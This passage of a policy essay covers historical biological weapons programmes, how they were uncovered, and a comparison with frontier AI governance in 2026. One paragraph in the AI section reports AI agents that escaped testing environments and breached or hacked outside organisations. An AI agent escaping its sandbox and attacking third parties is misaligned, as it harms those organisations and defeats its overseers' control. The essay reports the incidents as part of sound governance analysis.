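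In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that let the visitors go to any non-military biological site, usually with 24 hours' notice. In 1993 and 1994 they returned to Obolensk and went to three new Russian sites. At all three they found signs of past weapons work, such as space for filling munitions and safety features far stronger than the current work needed. But the Russians defined each site narrowly, so if the visitors wanted to see a suspicious building next door, they had to give up a visit somewhere else.

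The visits stopped for several reasons. Russia refused access to its military laboratories, which Kelly considered the heart of the programme. It also insisted on return visits, although the British and American governments had wanted to investigate only Russia. Russian teams visited two Pfizer sites, which the drug company allowed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. This alarmed the American drug industry, and Kelly believed the industry's reaction contributed to the US rejection of the protocol in 2001. A British company, Evans Medical, handled its Russian visitors comfortably and showed that it had done nothing illegal. The governments also had other business with one another that looked more likely to succeed. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about the process and got no reply.

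Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed Pasechnik's account but had produced no "smoking gun". The visits offer some support for inspection, because trained visitors recognised weapons work even after the hosts had cleaned up. But the visitors knew where to go mainly because of the defectors, and they never saw a military site.

It is hard to say when the programme ended. Gorbachev ordered Biopreparat to stop weapons work in May 1990, but according to Koblentz its director inserted a loophole in the decree and then kept the text from his own institutes. Yeltsin issued another order in 1992, and a lack of money forced some laboratories into civilian work. Russian officials have since gone back to saying the programme was purely defensive, and the military laboratories remain closed to outsiders.

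### Iraq

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, was in charge of Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq revived its biological programme in the mid-1980s and took about five years to get from research to production. The programme depended on a small group of scientists and, by the American estimate, cost $100–200 million in total.

Iraq had signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so the ban did not fully bind it while it was making the weapons. No group of exporters had a common list of biological goods to control. Culture collections in the United States and France sold Iraq disease-causing strains on orders that named ordinary customers, such as a university or a ministry, and the American shipments had export licences. European companies sold Iraq growth medium, the nutrient mixture for growing microbes. When Iraq failed to obtain a licence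 for large Swiss fermenters, it took equipment from a domestic veterinary vaccine laboratory. Export controls could inconvenience Iraq in the 1980s, but a country with its own vaccine industry had another source of equipment.

American intelligence saw part of the danger. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US military vaccinated some of its troops against anthrax and botulinum toxin, which were Iraq's main agents. But American intelligence did not know about al-Hakam, Iraq's main production plant. Koblentz quotes a senior defence official who said that "not even the most alarmed people" had thought Iraq was so advanced.

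After the war, the Security Council required Iraq to disarm and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure it did. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere without conditions, and severe economic sanctions were to stay in place until Iraq complied. No biological inspectors outside Iraq have had comparable powers. Even so, UNSCOM made slow progress. In August 1991 Iraq admitted only to military research, which it called defensive. Inspectors visited al-Hakam that autumn, and Iraqi officials told them it made animal feed.

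The breakthrough came from foreign suppliers' and governments' sales records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of growth medium in the late 1980s, many times what its hospitals could use. When inspectors asked where it had gone, Iraqi officials said that rioters had destroyed the surplus in provincial hospitals, but they could not support this claim, and about 17 tonnes remained unexplained. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, though it denied having put them in weapons.

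Kamel fled to Jordan five weeks later. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads, and led inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with documents that it said Kamel had hidden. Kelly, who also worked for UNSCOM, compares the case with the Soviet one and writes that Iraq kept up its denials until a defector exposed it. The inspectors deserve more credit than that, because they had obtained the first admission on their own before Kamel fled. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of al-Hakam, which effectively ended the programme.

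The Iraqi case is the strongest evidence that intrusive inspection can expose biological weapons. Inspectors compared two sets of figures and kept asking about the difference, without finding a stockpile or catching anyone at work. But they needed four years, and they had powers that the Security Council could impose only on a defeated country. Kelly thought other states were unlikely to accept anything similar.

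UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998. In October 2002 the CIA wrongly reported that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a programme larger and more advanced than in 1991. Some of the evidence came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said he had worked on mobile weapons laboratories. After the invasion of March 2003, American forces found two trailers that seemed to fit his description. The State Department's intelligence bureau and British specialists disputed that the trailers were weapons laboratories, and the leading alternative explanation was that they made hydrogen for weather balloons. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no biological weapons, and Curveball later admitted that he had lied.

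UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and stayed until just before the war. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no sign of a revived programme. They visited the site that Curveball had described and found that a wall blocked the path of his supposed trucks. The inspectors came closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies, but governments chose to act on the agencies' version.

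The inspectors did contribute to the mistake by repeatedly reporting that Iraq could not account for all its old anthrax, which many people took to mean that Iraq still had it. Investigators later learned that Iraqi scientists had poured some of it away in 1991 near one of Saddam's palaces and had been afraid to say so.

A gap in a country's records is strong evidence of hidden weapons only if innocent explanations are unlikely. In 1995 nobody could suggest a believable civilian use for so much growth medium. In 2003 there was an obvious innocent explanation, since Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records. Suppose 90 percent of governments hiding old stocks fail to account for them, and so do 60 percent of those that destroyed theirs in secret. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a gap would raise the probability of hidden stocks from 50 percent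 to only 60 percent.

### South Africa

Project Coast was the chemical and biological weapons programme of South Africa's apartheid government. It began in 1981 under Wouter Basson, an army doctor, who nominally answered to the surgeon-general of the armed forces. Much of the work took place in companies that looked private but belonged to the military. Delta G Scientific dealt with chemicals and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories with biology.

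South Africa's programme was tiny beside the Soviet one and had a different purpose. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, found no evidence that Roodeplaat made or stored large quantities of biological agents. Its scientists worked on poisons and germs for murdering individual opponents without leaving a trace. At least once, people in the programme tried to infect a whole community with a biological agent. *Special Investigation into Project Coast*, a chapter in the report of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, puts the spending at tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of rand. Some of the money was not spent as intended. Chris Oppermann reported in the *Mail & Guardian* that ten shareholders in Roodeplaat became millionaires when the army closed the project.

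South Africa had ratified the Convention in 1975, so its biological weapons work was illegal from the start, and the country was also under a UN arms embargo. Basson still got help from abroad. He visited Taiwan's chemical and biological defence facilities and attended a conference in Texas, and other officers exchanged information with Israel and West Germany. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission concluded that the programme would have been impossible without some foreign assistance, though it could not establish how much each government knew.

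There were many signs of the South African programme. Air University, a US Air Force institution, lists accusations that South Africa took part in chemical and biological attacks during the Rhodesian war of 1976–79, although Gould and Folb could not link those attacks to Project Coast. In 1989 somebody poisoned the Reverend Frank Chikane, a prominent opponent of apartheid. In January 1992 soldiers in Mozambique fell ill near the South African border, and a retired general later told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that South Africans had attacked them as a training exercise. The UN team sent to Mozambique that year could not confirm an attack, so the United Nations may have come close to discovering the programme without realising it.

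The American and British governments knew enough by 1993 to complain to the South African government, but they did so in private, and neither used the Convention's procedures for suspected violations. Basson and the surgeon-general, Daniel Knobel, later claimed that the two governments mainly wanted to keep the programme out of the hands of the African National Congress, which was about to win power.

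The public learned the details through criminal investigations that had little to do with the Convention. South Africa's office for serious economic offences began investigating the project's finances in 1992. In January 1997 the narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy. At an associate's home the authorities found trunks full of Project Coast documents, including a list of poisoned food, drink and cigarettes that Roodeplaat's head of research had prepared.

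A few months before the arrest, Knobel had assured the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the programme was defensive. Because of the trunks, the Commission investigated further and held public hearings in June and July 1998. The government asked for closed sessions, partly to protect countries that might have helped the programme. The Commission refused but let a government lawyer attend to prevent the release of weapons information. Knobel conceded that the list could not have been part of a legitimate defensive programme. The Commission found that he and other commanders had been "grossly negligent" and had approved spending on work they did not understand.

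In 1991 President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the production of lethal chemical agents, and Project Coast closed officially in 1995, after the change of government. No foreign inspector or international body played a part in ending it. Koblentz notes that the managers failed to account properly for the project's documents and materials, which remained a danger for years. A South African court acquitted Basson of all charges in April 2002.

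Gould and Folb found that Project Coast had escaped both the armed forces' normal accounting and the security checks that applied to secret projects. Its history suggests that an auditor with the power to examine secret budgets would be a useful layer of prevention, because an auditor doesn't need to understand biology to question why a laboratory has only one customer.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Asahara taught that the end of the world was coming and eventually decided that the sect should hasten it. By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices abroad. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, roughly a dozen people close to Asahara carried out the attacks.

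Japan passed a law against biological weapons in 1982 to carry out the Convention, but no agency was looking for private groups that might break it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) gives the best account of what Aum did. It draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early part of the study, says that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about biological weapons before. The police had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had actually killed people.

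Aum tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and again in 1993, and anthrax in 1993. Its targets included two American naval bases, Narita airport and Japan's parliament. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. Aum members breathed in their own product without harm. One reportedly fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

The police missed several chances to uncover Aum's weapons programme. In 1989 members of the sect murdered a lawyer representing recruits' families, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge was found in the family's home, but the police treated the case as a disappearance for years. Aum was a registered religious organisation, and Japanese officials were wary of interfering with religion. In 1993, after Aum tried to spread anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in Tokyo, neighbours complained about a foul smell. Police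 collected samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack two years later.

In June 1994 the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Detectives spent months suspecting a local man whose wife was among the victims. Late that year they found traces of sarin production near an Aum compound and began planning a raid. Before the raid could take place, Aum members released sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The police raided the sect two days later and arrested Asahara in May. The biological attacks became public through the investigation and trials that followed.

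The police had once interrupted the programme without knowing it. In autumn 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect assumed a raid was coming, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992.

Danzig attributes the failure mainly to a lack of practical skill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that he said, when the study appeared, that making a chemical weapon is more like following a recipe, while a biologist needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". The head of Aum's biological work had trained in veterinary medicine and virology but lacked experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks the sect probably never had a strain capable of causing serious harm. Even with such a strain, its production and spraying methods would probably have failed. Asahara came to suspect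 that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Aum decided against ordering dangerous cultures from an official collection, presumably because investigators could have traced the purchase. It used riskier and less reliable sources instead, which may be the main reason its biological attacks failed. Fear of leaving a record perhaps protected Tokyo more than the police did, which suggests that a layer of prevention can work without anyone noticing.

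Aum's failures should not reassure us too much. Bleek calls the sect's approach "often bungling" and warns that a future group may be more competent. Because nobody punished the sect, it kept going after each failure and eventually succeeded with a weapon that was easier to make.

### What today's layers might have changed

DNA screening would have made little difference to these programmes, because three relied on natural strains and the Soviet Union did its own genetic engineering. Today's export controls would have affected Iraq most, since it could not have bought the same strains and equipment so easily. Codes of conduct might have warned Pasechnik sooner about what he was joining, but a Soviet scientist would still have had no safe way to report it without leaving the country.

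The answers in the last column of the table are judgements, and they assume that inspectors could enter undeclared and military sites at short notice. The draft protocol would have allowed this only after a vote, and the Convention does not allow it at all.

| Programme | How it came to light | Would today's layers have caught it? | Would inspection have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Defectors, then visits | Probably not. The state made its own equipment and supervised its own laboratories. Outside monitoring might have raised suspicion sooner. | Probably in part. Visitors recognised weapons work at Biopreparat, but Moscow could have refused access to army sites. Refusal would itself have been a warning. |
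| Iraq | UN inspectors' accounting, then a defector | Quite possibly. Suppliers would need licences for most of what Iraq bought, though it could still divert equipment from its own vaccine industry. | Yes, and it did, after four years and with exceptional powers. |
| South Africa | Fraud and drug investigations, then public hearings | Doubtful. Foreign contacts might be more cautious now, but the government was protecting the programme. | Doubtful. The quantities were small and the laboratories looked commercial. Inspectors who checked ownership and budgets would have had a better chance. |
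| Aum Shinrikyo | The sarin attack of 1995 | Fairly likely, if police tested samples promptly and shared what they knew. Controls on cultures would also help. | No. Treaty inspectors visit sites that belong to states or known industries. An ordinary police search could have found it. |

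## How well has the web worked?

Governments and companies built most of today's safeguards after those four programmes had ended, and the record since then looks much better. No terrorist has killed large numbers of people with germs, and no government admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them. It is much harder to judge how much the web contributed to this. It seems to have worked best against terrorists, while its effect on governments is uncertain. It has done least to give governments reason to trust one another.

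### Counting attacks

Biological terrorism is very rare. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of the more than 200,000 events in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons, or about 0.02 percent. *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 attacks for the same years. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone.

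*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* reports a much higher figure of 123 events involving biological agents between 1990 and 2020, most commonly the plant poison ricin. Such totals depend partly on whether compilers include hoaxes, threats and toxins. The number of deaths is small in all of these counts.

### What 51 quiet years can prove

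The Convention took effect about 51 years ago, and nobody has confirmed a mass-casualty biological attack since. If something has not happened in n years, the highest yearly chance that fits the record is about 3 divided by n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 51 years, it gives a yearly chance of nearly 6 percent.

If the chance of a mass-casualty attack were 5.9 percent every year, the chance of 51 years in a row without one would be 0.941⁵¹, or between 4 and 5 percent, which is lucky but not incredible. The same yearly chance implies a 45 percent chance of at least one such attack in the next decade. The 5.9 percent is a ceiling, not an estimate, so the true figure could be a hundred times lower. But we can't tell from the record alone whether it is, and it would take 300 years without an attack to bring the ceiling down to 1 percent.

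The calculation also rests on three assumptions, all of them doubtful:

- **The chance stays constant.** The rule treats 1980 and 2026 alike, although biologists can do far more now.
- **The years are independent.** In reality an arms race or a violent movement could raise the danger for a decade at a time. Fifty-one linked years contain less information than 51 separate ones, so the true ceiling would be higher.
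- **People would notice an attack.** In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee sect in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed food handlers until the sect's leader accused some of his former associates a year later. Nobody died, but a deadlier attack could also pass for a natural outbreak. Anthrax killed nearly 200 people in Rhodesia between 1978 and 1980, and specialists still disagree about whether somebody spread it deliberately.

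The record is even less useful for judging the web itself. Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 percent with the web and would be 2 percent without it. The chance of 51 years without such an attack would then be 60 percent with the web and 36 percent without it. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the web had halved the danger or had no effect should end up only about 63 percent confident that it had halved the danger.

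### Other reasons for the quiet

The most obvious rival explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make and use. Aum Shinrikyo had money, time and no police interference for years, and its biological attacks still failed.

Biological weapons may also be of little use to an army. In Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection that NTI commissioned, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that having a pandemic germ brings risk and no benefit, because a germ that spreads easily will eventually reach the attacker's own population. Their logic is sound, but governments do not always follow it; the Soviet Union, for example, made weapons from smallpox and plague.

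Fear of retaliation could be another reason. Siegmann notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. She doubts that this threat deters biological attacks well, because it works only if the victim can quickly identify the attacker. Luck may also have played a part.

Evidence of different kinds would help to tell these explanations apart:

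| Explanation | What would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| The web stops attackers | Refused orders and licences that police later trace to real plots | Very little, because companies and governments keep most such cases confidential |
| The work is too hard | Groups that get what they need and still fail | Aum fits in part, though it probably never had a dangerous strain |
| The weapons are not useful | Governments that could build them and decide not to | Most countries with programmes gave them up by the time they joined the Convention |
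| Retaliation deters | Governments that have the weapons but hold back against a nuclear-armed enemy | Iraq had filled bombs and warheads by the 1991 Gulf War and did not use them, but its reasons are disputed |
| Luck | Serious attempts that failed for reasons nobody planned | Aum again, since a more competent sect might have succeeded |

These explanations overlap. If Aum avoided official culture collections for fear of leaving a trail, some of its difficulty was the web's doing.

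The third row of the table weakens the case that the Convention worked. If governments had already abandoned their weapons when they joined, as the United States had, the treaty formalized their decision rather than causing it. It may still have discouraged them from starting again.

DNA suppliers, licensing offices and police forces probably hold the best unused evidence. If they published how many refusals led to an investigation, and how many investigations found a real plot, outsiders could begin to separate the web's effect from other causes.

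### Accusations that nobody can settle

In its report on other countries' compliance during 2024, the US State Department (2025) accused two governments of breaking the Convention and raised concerns about two more.

- **Russia** has an offensive programme, in the department's view, because it absorbed the Soviet one and never dismantled it. The department points to costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, and to yearly declarations that have never mentioned the defence ministry's sites.
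- **North Korea** has a dedicated national programme. It has sent in one yearly declaration, in 1990, which reported that it had nothing to declare.
- **China** does military research on toxins that worries the department. The department also cannot tell whether China eliminated an earlier weapons programme, which it believes lasted from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s.
- **Iran** has not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes, according to the department. But the department does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open, and it admits that it has trouble telling Iran's permitted work from banned work.

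China says that it has never had an active programme, and Iran has publicly renounced biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. Russian officials describe even the Soviet work as defensive. In June 2026 Russia's defence ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported its accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry cited a map of laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories also study these diseases, so the map would not prove a breach even if it were accurate.

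Bertherat and colleagues cite a study of 44 countries suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. It concluded that 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one, so suspicion was right only about half the time. American findings draw on secret intelligence and may well be more accurate, but the same kind of intelligence was badly wrong about Iraq in 2002.

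Countries can also drop accusations without resolving them. In 2003 the United States said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort. By 2010 it was reporting that the available information did not indicate banned activity, and it raised no problem in its 2024 report. It remains unclear whether Cuba ended such an effort or never had one.

Inspectors have settled at least some doubts of this kind. Libya faced accusations for two decades before it promised in 2003 to give up its unconventional weapons, and the inspections that followed found no evidence of a biological programme. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers ricin and has inspectors, and then declared in 2014 that it had made ricin.

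For most biological agents, nobody has the right to make such checks. After an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). The death may have had nothing to do with weapons, but foreign governments have no right to visit the institute to find out, just as they had no right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979.

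The Convention's yearly declarations have not made up for this. China has filed one every year since 1989, but the United States still suspects it. The United States held no talks with Russia or Iran about their compliance in 2024. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the US Senate that arms control without verification and enforcement offers only "the illusion of security". This position is surprising because the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, but his remedy is the AI system that President Trump announced, not a new inspectorate.

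### Strong norm, uneven protection

SIPRI (2026) describes a strong norm against biological weapons that governments have struggled to turn into effective institutions. National figures support this. Countries averaged 38.9 out of 100 on the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which scores their ability to prevent and handle outbreaks. Few countries oversee dual-use research, and some parties to the Convention have never filed a yearly declaration.

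A high score on the index does not guarantee a good response to an outbreak. The United States came first with 75.9, although COVID-19 had already killed about 800,000 Americans when the index came out. A low score may also matter less in a country with no advanced laboratories or DNA suppliers. Countries with plenty of biotechnology and few rules are more worrying.

Even well-regulated countries have gaps in their controls. *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) describes the discovery of thousands of vials of suspicious material in Reedley, California. Some were labelled as dangerous germs, though the labels do not show what anyone meant to do with the vials. The Select Agent Program inspects laboratories that register, so it could miss an unregistered owner for a long time.

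### Verification, more layers or better incentives

Dando and Whitby believe that the failure to strengthen the Convention wasted two decades. Their argument about trust is strong, since governments in 2026 are making accusations that they have no agreed way to test. Their argument is weaker if it means that the protocol would have exposed a programme like the one the United States believes Russia has. Russia could have kept inspectors out of its military sites, as it did in the 1990s. Still, an international agency would by now have had about twenty years to train inspectors and learn from its mistakes. Dando and Whitby also point out that the biological and chemical treaties overlap on toxins and on bioregulators, natural substances that control processes in the body. American concerns about China and Iran involve these substances, so they might be a good place to start strengthening the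 Convention.

In *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, DiEuliis and Giordano (2026) argue that vaccines and disease surveillance cannot deter an attacker on their own, because they take effect only after an attack. They want governments to add earlier layers by disrupting weapons programmes through export controls, sanctions, visa restrictions and even cyber operations. These measures could slow a programme without the suspect's consent, but they depend on one government's secret intelligence, so they do nothing to convince anyone else. DiEuliis and Giordano themselves warn that such pressure could drive programmes further out of sight or hamper useful research.

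A third approach concentrates on what governments want. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in the NTI collection, accept that denying materials and expertise can work against terrorists, but think it may be impossible against a state, which has money and trained scientists. They would therefore change the state's calculation by making biology more transparent, tracing attacks to their source and punishing violators.

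If, for example, a government values a secret programme at 10 units and would lose 50 from exposure, the threat should deter it only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 10 percent. But a country already under heavy sanctions has less to lose. The United States penalised several Russian institutes and companies over chemical and biological weapons in 2024, and it still reports that Russia has an active programme.

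Other governments also have to believe the accusation before they will help punish the accused state. Supporters of better incentives therefore need evidence that does not come only from the accuser, which is much the same thing Dando and Whitby need. The existing layers are a reasonable defence against small groups, but it is hard to see how incentives could work well on states without some form of verification.

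### AI and the difficulty of the work

If biological attacks have been rare largely because they are difficult, anything that makes them easier is a serious concern. SIPRI reports that advances in AI, synthetic biology and automated laboratories are making biological research faster and opening it to more people. DiEuliis and Giordano go further, saying that abilities once limited to state programmes are coming within reach of smaller states, non-state groups and even skilled individuals. They offer no measurements, and even the signatories of the June 2026 letter on DNA screening called the evidence mixed.

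Part of the uncertainty is about which kind of difficulty matters. An AI model can explain a scientific paper or answer a beginner's questions at any hour, which a textbook can't do. Aum's biologists mainly lacked practical skill and a suitable strain, and written advice replaces neither. Laboratory automation might eventually replace some of that skill, which is a good reason to consider it together with AI.

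AI could strain the web by helping only a few people. Suppose 1,000 people want to make a biological weapon, only one of them has the ability, and the layers stop 79 percent of competent attempts. On average, 0.21 attempts would succeed. If AI raised the number of capable people from one to three, the average would rise to 0.63, even though every layer worked as well as before. To bring the risk back to its old level, the layers would have to stop 93 percent of competent attempts. Some layers may instead get worse, as when DNA screening software missed AI-redesigned proteins in the 2025 test.

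AI probably helps governments less than it helps small groups, because governments can already hire experts, though the State Department thinks China could use publicly available AI tools in work relevant to biological weapons. The threat from non-state actors, where the web's record has been best, may change the most. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must now also cover AI-enabled risks.

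AI also undermines the assumption of a constant yearly chance. If it changed the odds three years ago, only the years since then are good evidence about the present danger. At the same 95 percent confidence level, three quiet years are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 63 percent. Hardly anyone believes the danger is that great, but they have to base that judgment on something other than the record.

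## Is frontier AI governance taking the same path?

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and no international inspector checks how companies train them. Governments and companies have instead added separate measures, much as they did for biology after the protocol talks collapsed. But European officials already have powers over AI companies that no international body has over a state's biological laboratories. Frontier AI also needs scarce chips and very large buildings, which may make it easier to inspect than biology.

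### What exists in December 2026

| Measure | Does it bind? | Current state | Nearest biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports | Yes, on exporters | In force, with hearings on chips that allegedly reached China | Licences based on the Australia Group's lists |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on developers operating in the EU | Enforceable since August 2026; inquiries into two companies | Canada's pathogen licences, which also cover private firms |
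| California and New York laws | Yes, on the largest developers | California's in force since January 2026; New York's starts in January 2027 | The uneven national laws under Article IV |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | Only if Congress passes them | Two bills and a discussion draft | Bills to make DNA screening compulsory |
| White House accord and early access to models | No | Six companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December | The first voluntary guidance on DNA screening |
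| China's rules and plans | At home, yes; abroad, no | Rules on public AI services in force; a new international organisation taking shape | China's biosecurity law and the Tianjin guidelines |
| Company safety policies | Partly, through California's law | Leading developers each have their own | Codes of conduct and the DNA industry's protocol |
| Government institutes and outside evaluators | Rarely | They mostly test models by agreement with developers | Health reviews that a country has to request |
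| UN scientific panel and yearly dialogue | No | Neither can inspect anything | The Convention's meetings |

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act sets rules on transparency and reducing risk, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can investigate suspected failures to comply and fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

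The first cases concern AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from testing environments. OpenAI's breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's hacked three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents. The Commission's AI Office thought the documents they volunteered were insufficient and formally asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

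The AI Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Convention also leaves out research, but the gap could matter more for AI because a company can run a powerful model internally long before customers see it.

US federal rules for the models themselves are formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets companies give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). President Trump had put off signing a broader version, reportedly after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

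In September SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By the end of the year each company should have an internal team monitoring safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by the end of January. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

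Three proposals in Congress would replace these promises with law. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- **FRONTIER** sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check developers.
- **MONITOR** also relies on independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the present system may be less voluntary than it looks.
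- **SAFE AI** would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies themselves could use them. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

SAFE AI is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, as with the bills on DNA screening.

California and New York already have laws on frontier AI. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. This gives company safety policies some legal force, although each company still decides most of what its policy contains. New York's law has similar aims.

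The chip controls resemble the biological export controls and share their main weakness, which is that officials who license the export of a fermenter can't easily check who uses it afterward. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume somebody can check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and Huang said he had been unaware of it.

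### Whether it amounts to a web

The parts of a web of prevention should inform, check or adjust to one another. The EU inquiries are the best example of checking, because the AI Office compared what the companies had disclosed with what it wanted to know and demanded the missing information. No office in Geneva can do the same with the yearly forms that governments submit about their laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention.

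Information sharing is less organised. Developers have to report serious incidents to the Commission and to California. The White House's AI task force has told them to report incidents too, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One escape could therefore produce reports to three governments that have no common procedure for comparing reports. A pattern across companies could be hard to see from any one office.

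American legislators have changed their proposals considerably in response to one another. An early House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its successor, the original FRONTIER Act, proposed uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The three proposals before Congress in December all leave stronger state laws in force. Rules would still vary by state, but states could continue to regulate AI if the federal authority proved weak.

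The measures share a serious weakness, however. Laws on both sides of the Atlantic use compute, the total processing power used to train a model, to decide which models deserve attention. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. A developer that understates its compute could escape several sets of rules with one false number, and another law with the same kind of threshold would not help much.

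A developer may not need to lie. It could train a very large "teacher" model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Customers would get much of the large model's ability, but a regulator who looked only at the smaller model's training would see nothing unusual.

Scholars expected an arrangement of this kind. In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether one central institution should govern AI internationally. They thought fragmentation had real costs, but that competing forums could also experiment and adapt, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). In 2024 Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, thought a regime complex was more likely than a single world agency. Maas's later book on AI governance uses regime complexity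 as one of its main lenses, according to a review, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

Later research supports the prediction, but the findings are not encouraging. The WAICO paper builds on a 2025 study that coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy, a heavy concentration in Europe and only weak differences in what the institutions do. In biology, customs officers, DNA suppliers and safety committees at least have different jobs. A hundred bodies that publish similar principles could all neglect the same tasks. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) adopts the label "weak regime complex" for international coordination on AI.

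The WAICO paper is about an organisation that China proposed in 2025. It draws on the theory of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build their own institutions to contest existing rules. If China and the West each end up with their own forum, an adviser in either will find it harder to compare reports from both.

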